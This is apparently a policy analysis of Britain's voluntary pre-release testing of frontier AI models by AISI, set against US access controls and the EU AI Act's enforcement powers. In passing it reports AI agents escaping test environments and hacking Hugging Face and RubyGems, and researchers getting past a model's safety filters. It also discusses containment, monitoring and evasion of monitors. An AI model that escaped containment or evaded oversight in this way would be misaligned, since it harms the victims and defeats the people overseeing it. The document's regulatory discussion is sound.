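On 16 September, Byrne wrote to the AI minister about regulation. In a reply dated 23 September, Narayan (2026) denied having sent cabinet colleagues a letter on AI regulation the week before, and enclosed an article he had written for the Times instead. He wrote that the government was examining how existing institutions and rules needed to respond as the technology developed. He did not mention Mythos 5.1, although the reply was an obvious place to say so if he thought a leading developer's refusal made legislation more likely.

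### The White House request

The next day, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for cyber security policy. According to Stan, a senior official told Politico that the White House had made the request "because they're American companies" and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model".

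Much of the coverage, including the Reuters story that Deccan Chronicle published as *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), repeats Politico's report. But a British official confirmed the claim to Bloomberg on 25 September, so it does not come only from American sources. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would comment.

Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked the request to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which had all launched on 22 September. The companies did not confirm the connection. The request probably covers Mythos 5.1 too, because Anthropic had already withheld that model from AISI, and Politico reported that the company seemed to have complied with the request so far.

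The White House said it wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. This makes some sense for Mythos 5.1, because a model that is good at finding unknown software flaws is useful to attackers, and a government would want to fix its own systems before more people have it. The reason is weaker for Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models, which had already launched when Politico published. Keeping a model from an allied government's testers protects very little once the company's customers have it.

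If the policy meant keeping new frontier models from AISI, it is also doubtful that it covered all of them. Jones reports that AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the same week that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and rated its hacking ability as "critical", so it was not a minor exception. Perhaps US agencies had finished with Astra by the time AISI got it. In that case, the policy determined who tested models first, and AISI's problem was having too little time to test them.

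Testing a model after American agencies can be almost as bad as not testing it at all. AISI had only a few days to test Fable 5's finished safeguards before launch. If American agencies use those days and the company then launches immediately, AISI receives the model at the same time as customers.

### How Washington gained control over access

At the start of 2026 the American system looked much like the British one. Its main tester, CAISI, was AISI's counterpart in the Commerce Department and also relied on agreements with AI companies. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May, while Anthropic and OpenAI continued under updated versions of their 2024 agreements, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

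On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary 30-day window before release for national security agencies to examine the models most capable of hacking. The order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). On paper, the US government therefore had little more power over a release than AISI did.

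On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules that restrict what American companies may supply to foreigners, to order the company to stop foreign nationals from using either model. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office, says the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours.

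A finding by Amazon researchers prompted the June order. They had got past Fable 5's filters and made the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, some of them made by other companies, could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down. But if its account is right, AISI had found something more serious before launch, when it sometimes got Fable 5 to carry out several malicious steps in a row. By September, Anthropic was letting every user of Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities, which is close to the behaviour that had led to the order. Companies therefore could not easily have predicted what would make Washington pull a model.

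The order also showed that AISI's early access did little for Britain once the US government stepped in. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that Britain was "not a bystander", because AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with access to both models before release. Westminster Brief records that a peer replied that Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to act. At the time, both models were still switched off for everyone, including British users.

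Anthropic and the Commerce Department negotiated in private for eighteen days. On 26 June the US government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic's foreign partners still had to wait for Mythos 5 while the company worked with the US government on wider access. In September, Anthropic gave much the same account of Mythos 5.1.

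OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June after the US government asked it to. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) reported that the National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office had asked the company to restrict the model to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. By mid-July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration dictated which companies could use new models from both developers.

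British access therefore depends on Washington. AISI can offer a company good testing and a good relationship, but the US government can take the company's main product off the market in an afternoon. Executive Order 14409 is voluntary, but after what happened to Anthropic in June, any developer had good reason to treat a White House request as close to an instruction. Another Commerce Department order like June's would directly cover AISI's British staff, because they are foreign nationals, regardless of what AISI had agreed with the company.

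When the controls ended, Anthropic also promised to give designated US agencies expanded early access to models that advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It would assign technical staff to work alongside the testers and provide computing power for their research. These promises strengthened the American testers' claim on the weeks before a launch, which AISI also needs. Anthropic said it wanted the rules written into "strong regulation", with a durable and transparent process for government involvement in releases.

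The US security review process was not transparent in September. US officials had met technology companies on 4 August, the day after Reuters published Narayan's interview, to finalise the reviews. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reported that the reviews would cover only closed models, and that it was unclear whether the White House would ever publish the details. Closed models are also the ones AISI needs permission to test. Ruberry's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported British fears that Washington would become the only reviewer of frontier models.

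CAISI, AISI's closest American partner, may also have been losing influence. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office cites a June Wall Street Journal article headlined "White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow". CAISI had tested models jointly with AISI since 2024. The September request came from a White House office with no history of joint testing with AISI, which may help explain why it put AISI last in the queue.

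### Access restored in October

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request. In a speech in London the next day, Narayan said that AISI would keep its access to models before release. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that he said Britain had worked closely with the United States to achieve this. He gave some of the credit to a recent summit with King Charles that had brought ministers and technology bosses together. The Telegraph said that Narayan had lobbied for the change.

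Neither government appears to have published any terms. According to The Straits Times, American developers could now give AISI early access without getting into trouble with the administration. The change allows companies to share models, but they are as free to refuse as they were before September. It does not guarantee AISI a minimum testing period or settle whether American agencies still go first. If they do, AISI could get access but have very little time to test.

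Narayan told Bloomberg he was "very confident" that Britain could test the latest models, but said a country relying on somebody else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He had described British access in July as "very tenuous". In the same speech he announced a task force to protect government systems from AI-driven attacks, and said two pilot projects had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 possible weak spots. So Britain wants these models for its own defences as well as for testing, which gives it another reason to avoid a quarrel with Washington.

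The reversal came as the Trump administration was becoming somewhat more open to safety rules. On 9 October its new AI task force had said developers must report security incidents involving their models. Britain had no such requirement, although several of the summer's incidents had become known late or by accident.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) eventually tested Mythos 5.1. Eight models, including Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, took part in the simulated hacking challenges whose results AISI published on 23 October. AISI had also worked with Anthropic on its investigation of the July attack, so the events of September had not ended their relationship.

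It is unclear whether AISI tested the next big releases, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, before they launched in November. They were the first good opportunity to check whether the October arrangement worked, but the government's habit of secrecy makes that difficult. In January an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. Narayan answered that the government did not give "a running commentary" on the models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament. This policy is odd because the government cites AISI's access when it defends voluntary testing.

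| Model | Released | AISI testing before release | AISI testing afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | Yes | Yes, for Mythos 5 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No | Yes, by 23 October |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Reportedly tested in the week of release | Yes, by 23 October |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Reportedly withheld | Yes, by 23 October |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly withheld | Unclear |
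| Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra | November | Unclear | Unclear |

### Did voluntary testing fail?

The case that voluntary testing failed is fairly simple. A leading developer released its most capable model without British testing, and no minister could delay the release, demand a copy of the model or fine the company. Anthropic had no duty to explain itself to the public, and the explanation it gave was one sentence about American organisations. Narayan had judged the system in July by access to these companies' models, and by that measure it had stopped working for at least one company.

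AISI's later work on Mythos 5.1 does not replace testing before release, when the developer can still fix what the testers find before the public uses the model. OpenAI tried to do this after AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards. By 23 October the public had been using Fable 5.1, which is Mythos 5.1 with more filters, for more than seven weeks.

The voluntary arrangement may still be good enough for most purposes if AISI gets early access to most models and sees the rest a few weeks late. It did not collapse in September, since OpenAI seems to have given AISI its strongest model in the same week that Anthropic withheld its own. Ministers restored access within three weeks of the White House request becoming public, much faster than Parliament could have passed a law. Few users had access to Mythos 5.1, and AISI could not have run its riskiest cyber tests in early September anyway.

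The pressure to withhold the models came from the US government. Anthropic had worked with AISI for years and continued to do so, so it does not seem to have decided that testing no longer suited it, which is the obvious risk with voluntary agreements. Ministers later used the risk of losing access as an argument against a British law, but Britain lost access in September without having passed one.

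On balance, voluntary testing failed in September, though only for a few weeks and a few models. The diplomacy that followed is better evidence that ministers could repair the arrangement than that it had been working. The repair also depended on the goodwill of an administration that had changed its access policy several times since June. Narayan practically admitted this when he declined to call the outcome permanent.

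It is less clear whether this failure was a reason to legislate, because a British law would have had limited force. If the Commerce Department had forbidden Anthropic to share Mythos 5.1 with foreigners, a British law requiring the company to submit the model would have forced it to disobey one of the two governments, and it would almost certainly have obeyed the American one. A law that applied only to models on sale in Britain would have covered Fable 5.1 but might not have covered Mythos 5.1, since Anthropic was not offering it there.

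But as far as anyone has reported, the White House only made a request in September. A company can more easily refuse one government's request if it has a legal duty to another, and Anthropic had no such duty to Britain. A British law might therefore have helped in September, though it would have been of little use in June, when Washington gave an order.

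## The EU AI Act and the British arrangement compared

On 2 August 2026, the day before Reuters published its interview with Narayan, the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained powers that no British minister has. It can now order AI developers to hand over documents or give access to a model, and fine those that refuse.

These powers come from the EU's AI Act, and AISI appears to lack them. But the Act leaves most testing to developers, and the Commission would rather talk to companies than punish them, so in practice the two systems are more alike than their reputations suggest.

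### What began on 2 August 2026

The Act has been in force since 1 August 2024, as the European Commission explains in its FAQ, and its parts have begun to apply in stages. Much of the coverage got the date wrong. Sandle wrote that the Act "came into force on Sunday", and Fortune (2026) had made the same mistake a few days earlier.

Developers of general-purpose models have had to follow the Act's rules since 2 August 2025. The European Commission could not enforce those rules until 2 August 2026, according to its guidance.

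European duties on frontier models already applied when the agents broke out in July 2026. The mistake matters because it suggests otherwise. It is less clear whether the Commission can fine a company for something it did before the fining power began.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the Act, delayed other parts of it. The duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, will start in December 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, they will start in August 2028 instead of August 2027. The Omnibus did not change the dates for the rules on frontier models or for most of the transparency rules, such as the duty to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot.

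*Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), written for the European Parliament's research service, explains that national authorities and the Commission share enforcement. The Commission handles general-purpose models through its AI Office.

### Which models the strictest rules cover

The Act's nearest equivalent to a frontier model is a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", or systemic-risk model for short. The European Commission uses "systemic risks" to mean risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time.

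Under *Article 51* of the Act, the law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. A modern AI chip can do roughly 10^15 of them a second, so 10,000 chips running at full speed would reach the threshold in about 12 days:

10^25 ÷ (10^15 × 10^4) = 10^6 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

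Real training runs take longer because chips rarely run at full speed. The threshold for counting as a general-purpose model is a hundred times lower, at 10^23 operations, according to the law firm Steptoe. Developers of models between the two thresholds mostly have to produce documents.

Computation is a crude measure of danger. A company that finds a more efficient way to train could build a model that is very good at hacking and still stay below the 10^25 threshold. The Act allows for this by letting the Commission add a model below the threshold to the class, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. The Commission can also change the threshold.

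The advantage of counting operations is that the duties can begin while a model is still in training. The developer knows before training starts roughly how much computation it will use, but nobody knows how well the model can hack until someone tests it.

Developers of systemic-risk models must follow the EU AI Act's strictest rules even if they publish the models' parameters. Article 53 exempts open-source models from some of the paperwork, but not those that pose systemic risk. This matters for the Chinese developers whose open-weight models trail the best closed models by a few months, and who have no testing agreements with AISI.

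### What developers must do

A developer must notify the Commission when it knows that it is developing a systemic-risk model. *Article 55* then imposes four main duties:

- **Evaluation.** The developer must test the model with state-of-the-art methods and document the results. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do something dangerous.
- **Mitigation.** It must assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the model's development, its release or its use.
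- **Incident reporting.** It must tell the AI Office about serious incidents, and what it might do about them, "without undue delay".
- **Security.** It must protect the model, and the hardware the model runs on, against attack.

These risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control and cyber offence, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. AISI looks for many of the same risks. But under the Act the developer evaluates the model, and Article 55 does not require it to send the model to the AI Office first. In July 2026 the Commission stated that developers must evaluate advanced models before putting them on the EU market, a duty that OpenAI's or Anthropic's own staff could carry out.

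The article is short and does not specify many details, such as how much testing is enough. A separate document, the Code of Practice, fills these in. Outside experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, drafted the Code, and the Commission endorsed it in 2025. Companies may choose to sign it and can then use it to show that they are meeting their legal duties. Those that do not sign have to satisfy the Commission in some other way.

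Euronews (2026) reported that most leading Western developers had signed the GPAI Code, with Meta the notable exception. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed. OpenAI also published an account of how its safety work matches the Code. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) covered that account two days before enforcement began. Meta must still comply with the Act and has to find its own way to prove that it does.

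According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), signatories have promised to reassess a model's risks after a serious incident, report cyber incidents, and add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. The Code also goes beyond the Act on testing because it calls for independent evaluators, with some exceptions, such as when a company has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The evaluator can be a private firm, so this still falls short of a government test.

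The Code's content is fairly close to the commitments that 16 companies made in Seoul in 2024, but the Code is backed by a statute. The EU has done roughly what Kyle promised for Britain, which was to move from a voluntary code to a statutory one.

### The Commission's powers

If the AI Office suspects that a company has released a model without testing it properly, it can start by talking to the company. If that doesn't resolve the matter, Article 91 lets the Commission demand the company's test records and any other information it needs to judge whether the company has complied. The demand must state its legal basis, a deadline and the possible fines for a misleading answer.

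If the records are not enough, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of the model under Article 92, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. It can also do this to investigate a systemic risk, particularly if the scientific panel has issued an alert. It may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets detailed and surprisingly strong rules on access. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure it runs on and "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". It can also make the company switch off logs that would show what the evaluators were doing. AISI has had extensive access to some models, including versions without their usual filters, but it gets only what each company agrees to give.

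Under *Article 93*, the Commission can then ask the company to reduce a systemic risk if its evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about that risk. It can also ask the company to restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it, though even a recall would do little about an open-weight model. A company that ignores a request can face a fine.

The Commission can also order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings if it sees an urgent risk of serious damage and preliminary evidence that a company has broken the Act. These measures can include keeping a model off the market, which no one in Britain can do.

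### How large a fine could be

*Article 101* caps a fine at 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the cap would be:

0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million

For a start-up with a turnover of €200 million, 3% would be €6 million, so the €15 million figure would apply, which is 7.5% of its turnover. The two figures are equal at a turnover of €500 million.

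Because the cap is based on the previous year's turnover, it can be low relative to a fast-growing company's current turnover. If a developer's turnover rises from €10 billion to €30 billion in a year, the largest possible fine is €300 million, or 1% of its current turnover. A developer might accept that fine to release a model before a competitor does, although an order to withdraw the model would hurt it much more.

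A company can be fined for breaking the Act's rules intentionally or negligently, and also for withholding information, ignoring a requested measure or refusing access to a model. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that a refusal is therefore punishable even if the model turns out not to be dangerous. This is the clearest difference from Britain, where a company can turn AISI down without breaking any law.

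This process is slow. The Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply, and the company can ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce the fine. The Commission has five years after the conduct to impose a fine, and that period restarts whenever it takes a step such as requesting information.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

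Two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, it was talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins, Foo reported for Reuters in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

In late August the EU used its new powers under the AI Act for the first time. It requested information from more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told the Act's scientific panel that the questions covered security, outside evaluation, and how companies monitor the use of their models. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

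OpenAI and Anthropic had by then voluntarily given the AI Office some documents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent the companies formal requests. This is a fairly good example of what the law adds, because AISI has no second step when a company's voluntary answer isn't good enough.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, and that these could begin that month or be delayed until January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission wanted to know more about the breaches, including whether they had affected any organisation based in the EU, but its spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The October headlines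 about an EU investigation were therefore premature, at least in the formal sense.

The Act's duty to report incidents had a poor start. In May, OpenAI models that had escaped from a test interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software for the Ruby programming language. OpenAI filed no incident report, a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv in September (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company.

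Soares describes this as a failure to submit a report that the Act requires. Euractiv more carefully notes that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before the duty applies. If OpenAI thought the RubyGems incident wasn't serious enough to report, it made a judgement that the Act initially leaves to developers. In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) complained at the end of November that companies were still deciding how, when and what to report after breakouts. By then the duty to report had applied in the EU for almost 16 months.

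### Does the Act reach a model still in testing?

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a good defence. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes a similar exclusion in the Act's rules on scope. The summer's break-ins happened during tests, so some lawyers think the Act doesn't cover them.

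The EU AI Act is product legislation, built on ideas such as "placing on the market", so it is awkward to apply when a model that nobody can buy attacks a real company. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, said that legal experts had not settled how far the AI Office can use its powers on a model before its release.

The Commission reads the law more broadly. It told Soares that developers must manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, from the start of its main training run to its retirement. It had already set out its view of that lifecycle in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Article 55 partly supports this reading, since it requires developers to deal with risks that may stem from a model's "development", a word that would have very little effect if the duties began only on release. The duty to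 notify the Commission about a model still under development also supports it.

A sensible compromise might depend on whether the company later sells the model in the EU. If it does, the Commission can argue that the company should have managed the risks of developing the model, including the risk that it would escape from a test. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 would be a fairly easy case under this approach. The internal research model that led the attack on Hugging Face would be harder, because a company could keep such a model in-house permanently.

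Even then, the Act might still apply to a model kept in-house. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts some internal use as placing a model on the market. For example, the Commission would have a stronger case for this if OpenAI used a model internally to provide a service to European customers than if researchers only ran experiments on it.

The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested another route, treating the break-ins as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. If that is right, whether the law covers this kind of accident depends partly on luck, a serious flaw in a duty to report.

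The Commission's argument is probably the stronger one for models that reach the market, but the weaker one for models that never do. No court has ruled on the question, and the companies would have strong reason to contest the Commission's position if it tried to fine them. A British law with the same exemption would have the same problem with internal deployment.

### Two events under both systems

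| Event | Britain | EU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A company releases a model without outside testing | Lawful. AISI can ask for the model, and ministers can negotiate or complain | The Act does not forbid it, but the company must have evaluated the model itself. The Commission can demand the records, then access to the model, and can fine the company or restrict sales |
| An agent escapes from a company's test and hacks someone | No general duty to tell AISI. The data protection regulator may act if the agent took personal data | The company must report a serious incident, if the Act covers the model. The Commission can demand information and may be able to impose a fine |

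AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release, but the release would not obviously have breached the Act. Anthropic had evaluated the model at length, and METR and some American bodies had also examined it. The Commission could still have asked for the test results and, if they seemed inadequate, for access to the model.

It is also doubtful whether Mythos 5.1 was on the EU market. Since the Act regulates models, the Commission could probably have learned much the same by asking about Fable 5.1, Mythos's publicly available twin, though not necessarily about the version with looser filters.

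The Act would not have settled a conflict with Washington either, because an American ban on sharing a model with foreigners would cover the Commission's evaluators as well as AISI's. The EU could have threatened a fine or kept the model out of its very large market, which is more than Britain could do, but the US government could still have shut down Anthropic's models at home.

The EU system looks better in the case of the Hugging Face attack, at least on paper. A working duty to report might have brought in the AI Office soon after OpenAI's staff first noticed trouble, perhaps before the attack. The RubyGems incident gives reason to doubt this, because the same duty applied when it happened in May and OpenAI filed no report.

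AISI's incident fits neither system well. The Act's duties fall on developers, but AISI was a government tester using someone else's model. The Commission may face a similar question about itself, because an outside expert evaluating a dangerous model for the AI Office could also let an agent escape.

### Who sees a model first

People who compare the two systems often say, broadly correctly, that Britain may see a model earlier, while the EU can impose penalties. Both points need qualification.

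The best evidence for Britain's head start is that it got access to Claude Mythos before the EU did earlier in 2026. Anthropic declined an invitation to discuss the model with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cyber security agency, reportedly because it came at short notice, according to the IAPP. OpenAI offered the Commission access to one of its new models. Anthropic later offered the cyber security agency access to Mythos, as Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe. Stan reports that the EU got access in June after seeking it for months. By then AISI, which has no power to demand anything, had tested Mythos Preview and was working on early checkpoints of Mythos 5.

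But AISI keeps its head start only as long as the companies and the White House allow it, and it lost that head start in September over Mythos 5.1.

The EU doesn't have to wait until a model is on sale. Developers have a duty to notify, so it should learn that a systemic-risk model exists while the developer is still working on it. Stan writes that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Article 92 doesn't mention release, and Gori's doubts about unreleased models apply here too. The emergency power to keep a model off the market would make little sense if the Commission could act only once the model was on sale. But the Commission needs some evidence of an infringement before it can use that power, and it may have none unless it can examine the model early.

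The Act does not provide for routine official testing of models. AISI expects to test each major Western model before launch, and usually does. The AI Office needs a reason to examine a particular model, and the Commission calls its technical dialogues with companies the "first tool of choice". The Commission says in its guidance that, in one important way, nothing would change in August 2026. Virkkunen had earlier stressed, correctly, that information and "where necessary, access to models will become mandatory", but the Commission plainly hopes not to insist very often.

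### The case for the Act and its critics

The Act's main strength is that it applies to companies that would rather not take part. AISI's agreements cover Western developers that want to co-operate, whereas the Commission's first requests also went to companies in Asia. A Chinese developer that offers a systemic-risk model in the EU has the same duties as Anthropic. The Commission may not be able to collect a fine from a company with no European office, but it could restrict the company's sales in the EU.

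The law also covers some of what went wrong in July. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators could restrict a developer's use of internet access in tests until it had fixed its safety problems. That would do more to prevent another incident like the one involving Hugging Face than a rule about testing before release would. But regulators could impose such a restriction only if the Commission won the argument about research.

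Pandit also sees a limit to the power to pull a model from the market. A company can say that it has fixed the fault, or that it has shut the model down and now uses a different one. By the time the Commission has sent its requests, read the replies and opened proceedings, the model may be two generations old. Four months after the powers began, the Commission was still assessing replies about incidents from the summer, and a fine before 2027 looked very unlikely.

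The AI Office is also short of people. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. Agence Europe had earlier counted 40 of the office's 140 staff working on AI safety. AISI, which does not administer fines, has more than 100 technical staff. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office had enough legal power but needed more political backing, resources and expertise.

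Some critics think the Commission is too satisfied with its existing measures. In September the head of Anthropic proposed slowing the development of frontier AI so that safety research could catch up. A Commission spokesperson responded that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, said information requests were a necessary first step but not enough to enforce the Act. The RubyGems episode and the dispute over research make the spokesperson's claim hard to accept without qualification.

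### The case for the British arrangement and its critics

AISI's strength is its testing. It broke GPT-5.5's safeguards before release, and OpenAI changed them. The Act can require OpenAI to run such a test, but a company's own testers may miss what an outsider would find, and they have less reason to report an awkward result. A company can also meet the duty to evaluate with work that only looks thorough, and the AI Office then has to spot the problem using documents the company wrote.

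The EU's action plan on AI and cyber security, in the version held by the Council of the EU, cites AISI's research on how quickly models are getting better at hacking. It also acknowledges that frontier capabilities mostly develop outside the EU.

The British arrangement is also more flexible, because AISI can change what it asks for when a new kind of model appears, without amending a threshold or waiting for a court to interpret "development". The British government would add that companies talk more freely to an institute that cannot fine them. That is plausible, but some evidence from the EU suggests that companies may co-operate more readily when the alternative is a formal order. OpenAI offered the Commission a model a few months before the fining powers began, knowing they were coming, and both companies handed over documents about the break-ins before the AI Office demanded any.

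The weakness of the British arrangement is that the government cannot compel access when voluntary testing fails. When AISI did not get access to Mythos 5.1, ministers had to lobby for it. When AISI could not check GPT-5.5's final safeguards, OpenAI released the model anyway. If the Commission had formally requested access in either case, it could have treated a refusal as an offence.

Britain gets some benefit from the Act without having passed it. A developer that evaluates a model and strengthens its safeguards for the EU will usually sell the same model, with the same safeguards, in Britain. But British officials have no matching right to see the paperwork. Incident reports go to the AI Office, which must keep them confidential, so AISI could learn about a European report late or not at all unless the company chose to share it.

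A government can both test models and have powers over the companies that make them. The Commission is already moving towards the British approach to testing by planning an EU evaluation capacity, which it expects to be working in 2027.

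## What a British law could contain

Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026, five weeks after opening its inquiry. The committee has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats. One of the Liberal Democrats, Charlie Maynard, had questioned Narayan about AISI's powers in July. *Guardrails for growth* lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for frontier AI, makes recommendations on each, and asks the government for a strategy explaining how existing and new laws would work together.

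The MPs argue that safety rules would be good for growth because the economic gains from AI depend on people trusting it. They cite figures suggesting that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output. That figure comes from the top of a range of OECD estimates, and the bottom would be nearer £12 billion. The MPs' case for a law is stronger where they describe what the government cannot do at present.

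### Access to models

One gap a law could fill is AISI's lack of statutory power to access models. A company that refused to give AISI a model would then be breaking the law. Such a law might have helped Anthropic resist the White House's request in September.

If an Act required only that developers give AISI access before release, they could comply without the testing being completed. OpenAI would have complied with GPT-5.5, although AISI could not check its final safeguards, and Anthropic would have complied with Fable 5, although AISI ran out of time to test it. A more useful Act would require developers to give AISI an early copy with the filters off, to measure what the model can do, and later the finished product, for a fixed period before release. If that period began only when AISI had a working copy, a developer could not use it up by delivering a faulty one.

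Developers would object to losing money while a finished model waited to be released, when competitors outside the rule would not have to wait. AISI could shorten the delay by measuring hacking ability while the developer was still building the safeguards, so that only the last tests would hold up the launch.

Another objection is that companies now give AISI more than any law would require, and would stop if they felt coerced. A statute could set a minimum and leave in place the existing agreements that go further. Companies might still become less willing to cooperate, and nobody can say how much less until a government tries it.

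### Independent verification

Even if AISI had full access to a model, the public might still know only what the developer chose to publish. The committee therefore lists the lack of independent verification of safety claims as a separate gap. It also lists the absence of safety evidence before release, which suggests that a developer should have to show why its model is safe enough before selling it. System cards already contain much of this evidence, but developers publish them too late to meet such a requirement.

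The prime minister has since endorsed part of this. On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that independent experts, who might work inside the labs, should be able to check whether developers manage risks effectively, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Byrne replied that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence on how it uses AI to keep AI safe.

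If Byrne is right, that is a fairly good argument for not letting the company decide what to redact. Some redactions are sensible, since details of how a monitor works would help an agent or a thief evade it. An Act could let the evaluator send the full version to AISI and publish a shorter one, with AISI deciding what to withhold.

The committee also hopes Britain can export AI assurance, the business of checking AI systems for a fee. But an assurance firm whose income depends on four or five developers has a reason not to upset them. It would help if the regulator chose the evaluator and billed the developer.

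### Internal deployment

The July incidents make this gap the most pressing of the ten, and it may also be the hardest for Britain to close. The committee wants controls on training and on the use of models before release, with "enforceable containment". Such a rule could require developers to keep the logs and to use the sealed test environments and live monitoring that might have prevented the July attacks.

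The gap is more serious because developers increasingly use AI in their own research. Burnham read MPs part of a letter dated 29 November, in which AISI warned that "AI companies are now using AI to build their next models". AISI was highly uncertain, but thought capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. If a developer uses a model for six months to help design its successor, the model's most consequential work may be done before any pre-release test begins.

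The obvious objection to inspections is secrecy, because companies guard their research more closely than their products and an inspector who sees a training run learns things that competitors would pay for. Other industries protect such information with confidentiality rules and criminal penalties for leaks, and AISI already handles unreleased models. A bigger difficulty is that most of this work happens in the United States, where British inspectors have no right of entry.

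### Incident reporting

On 4 September, Onwurah wrote to Narayan for the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asking what reporting requirements applied to an incident like OpenAI's and whether he thought them adequate. Britain had no general requirement for AI developers to report such incidents. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before Parliament, dealt with the related problem of reporting cyber incidents. Howse (2026) reports in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that the government had broadened the test for when providers of essential, digital and managed services must report one.

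If an escaped agent broke into a British water company, the company, as the victim, might have to report the attack, while the agent's developer could stay silent. The BIST Committee calls for mandatory reporting in AI, and Burnham's principles include developers reporting incidents "rapidly".

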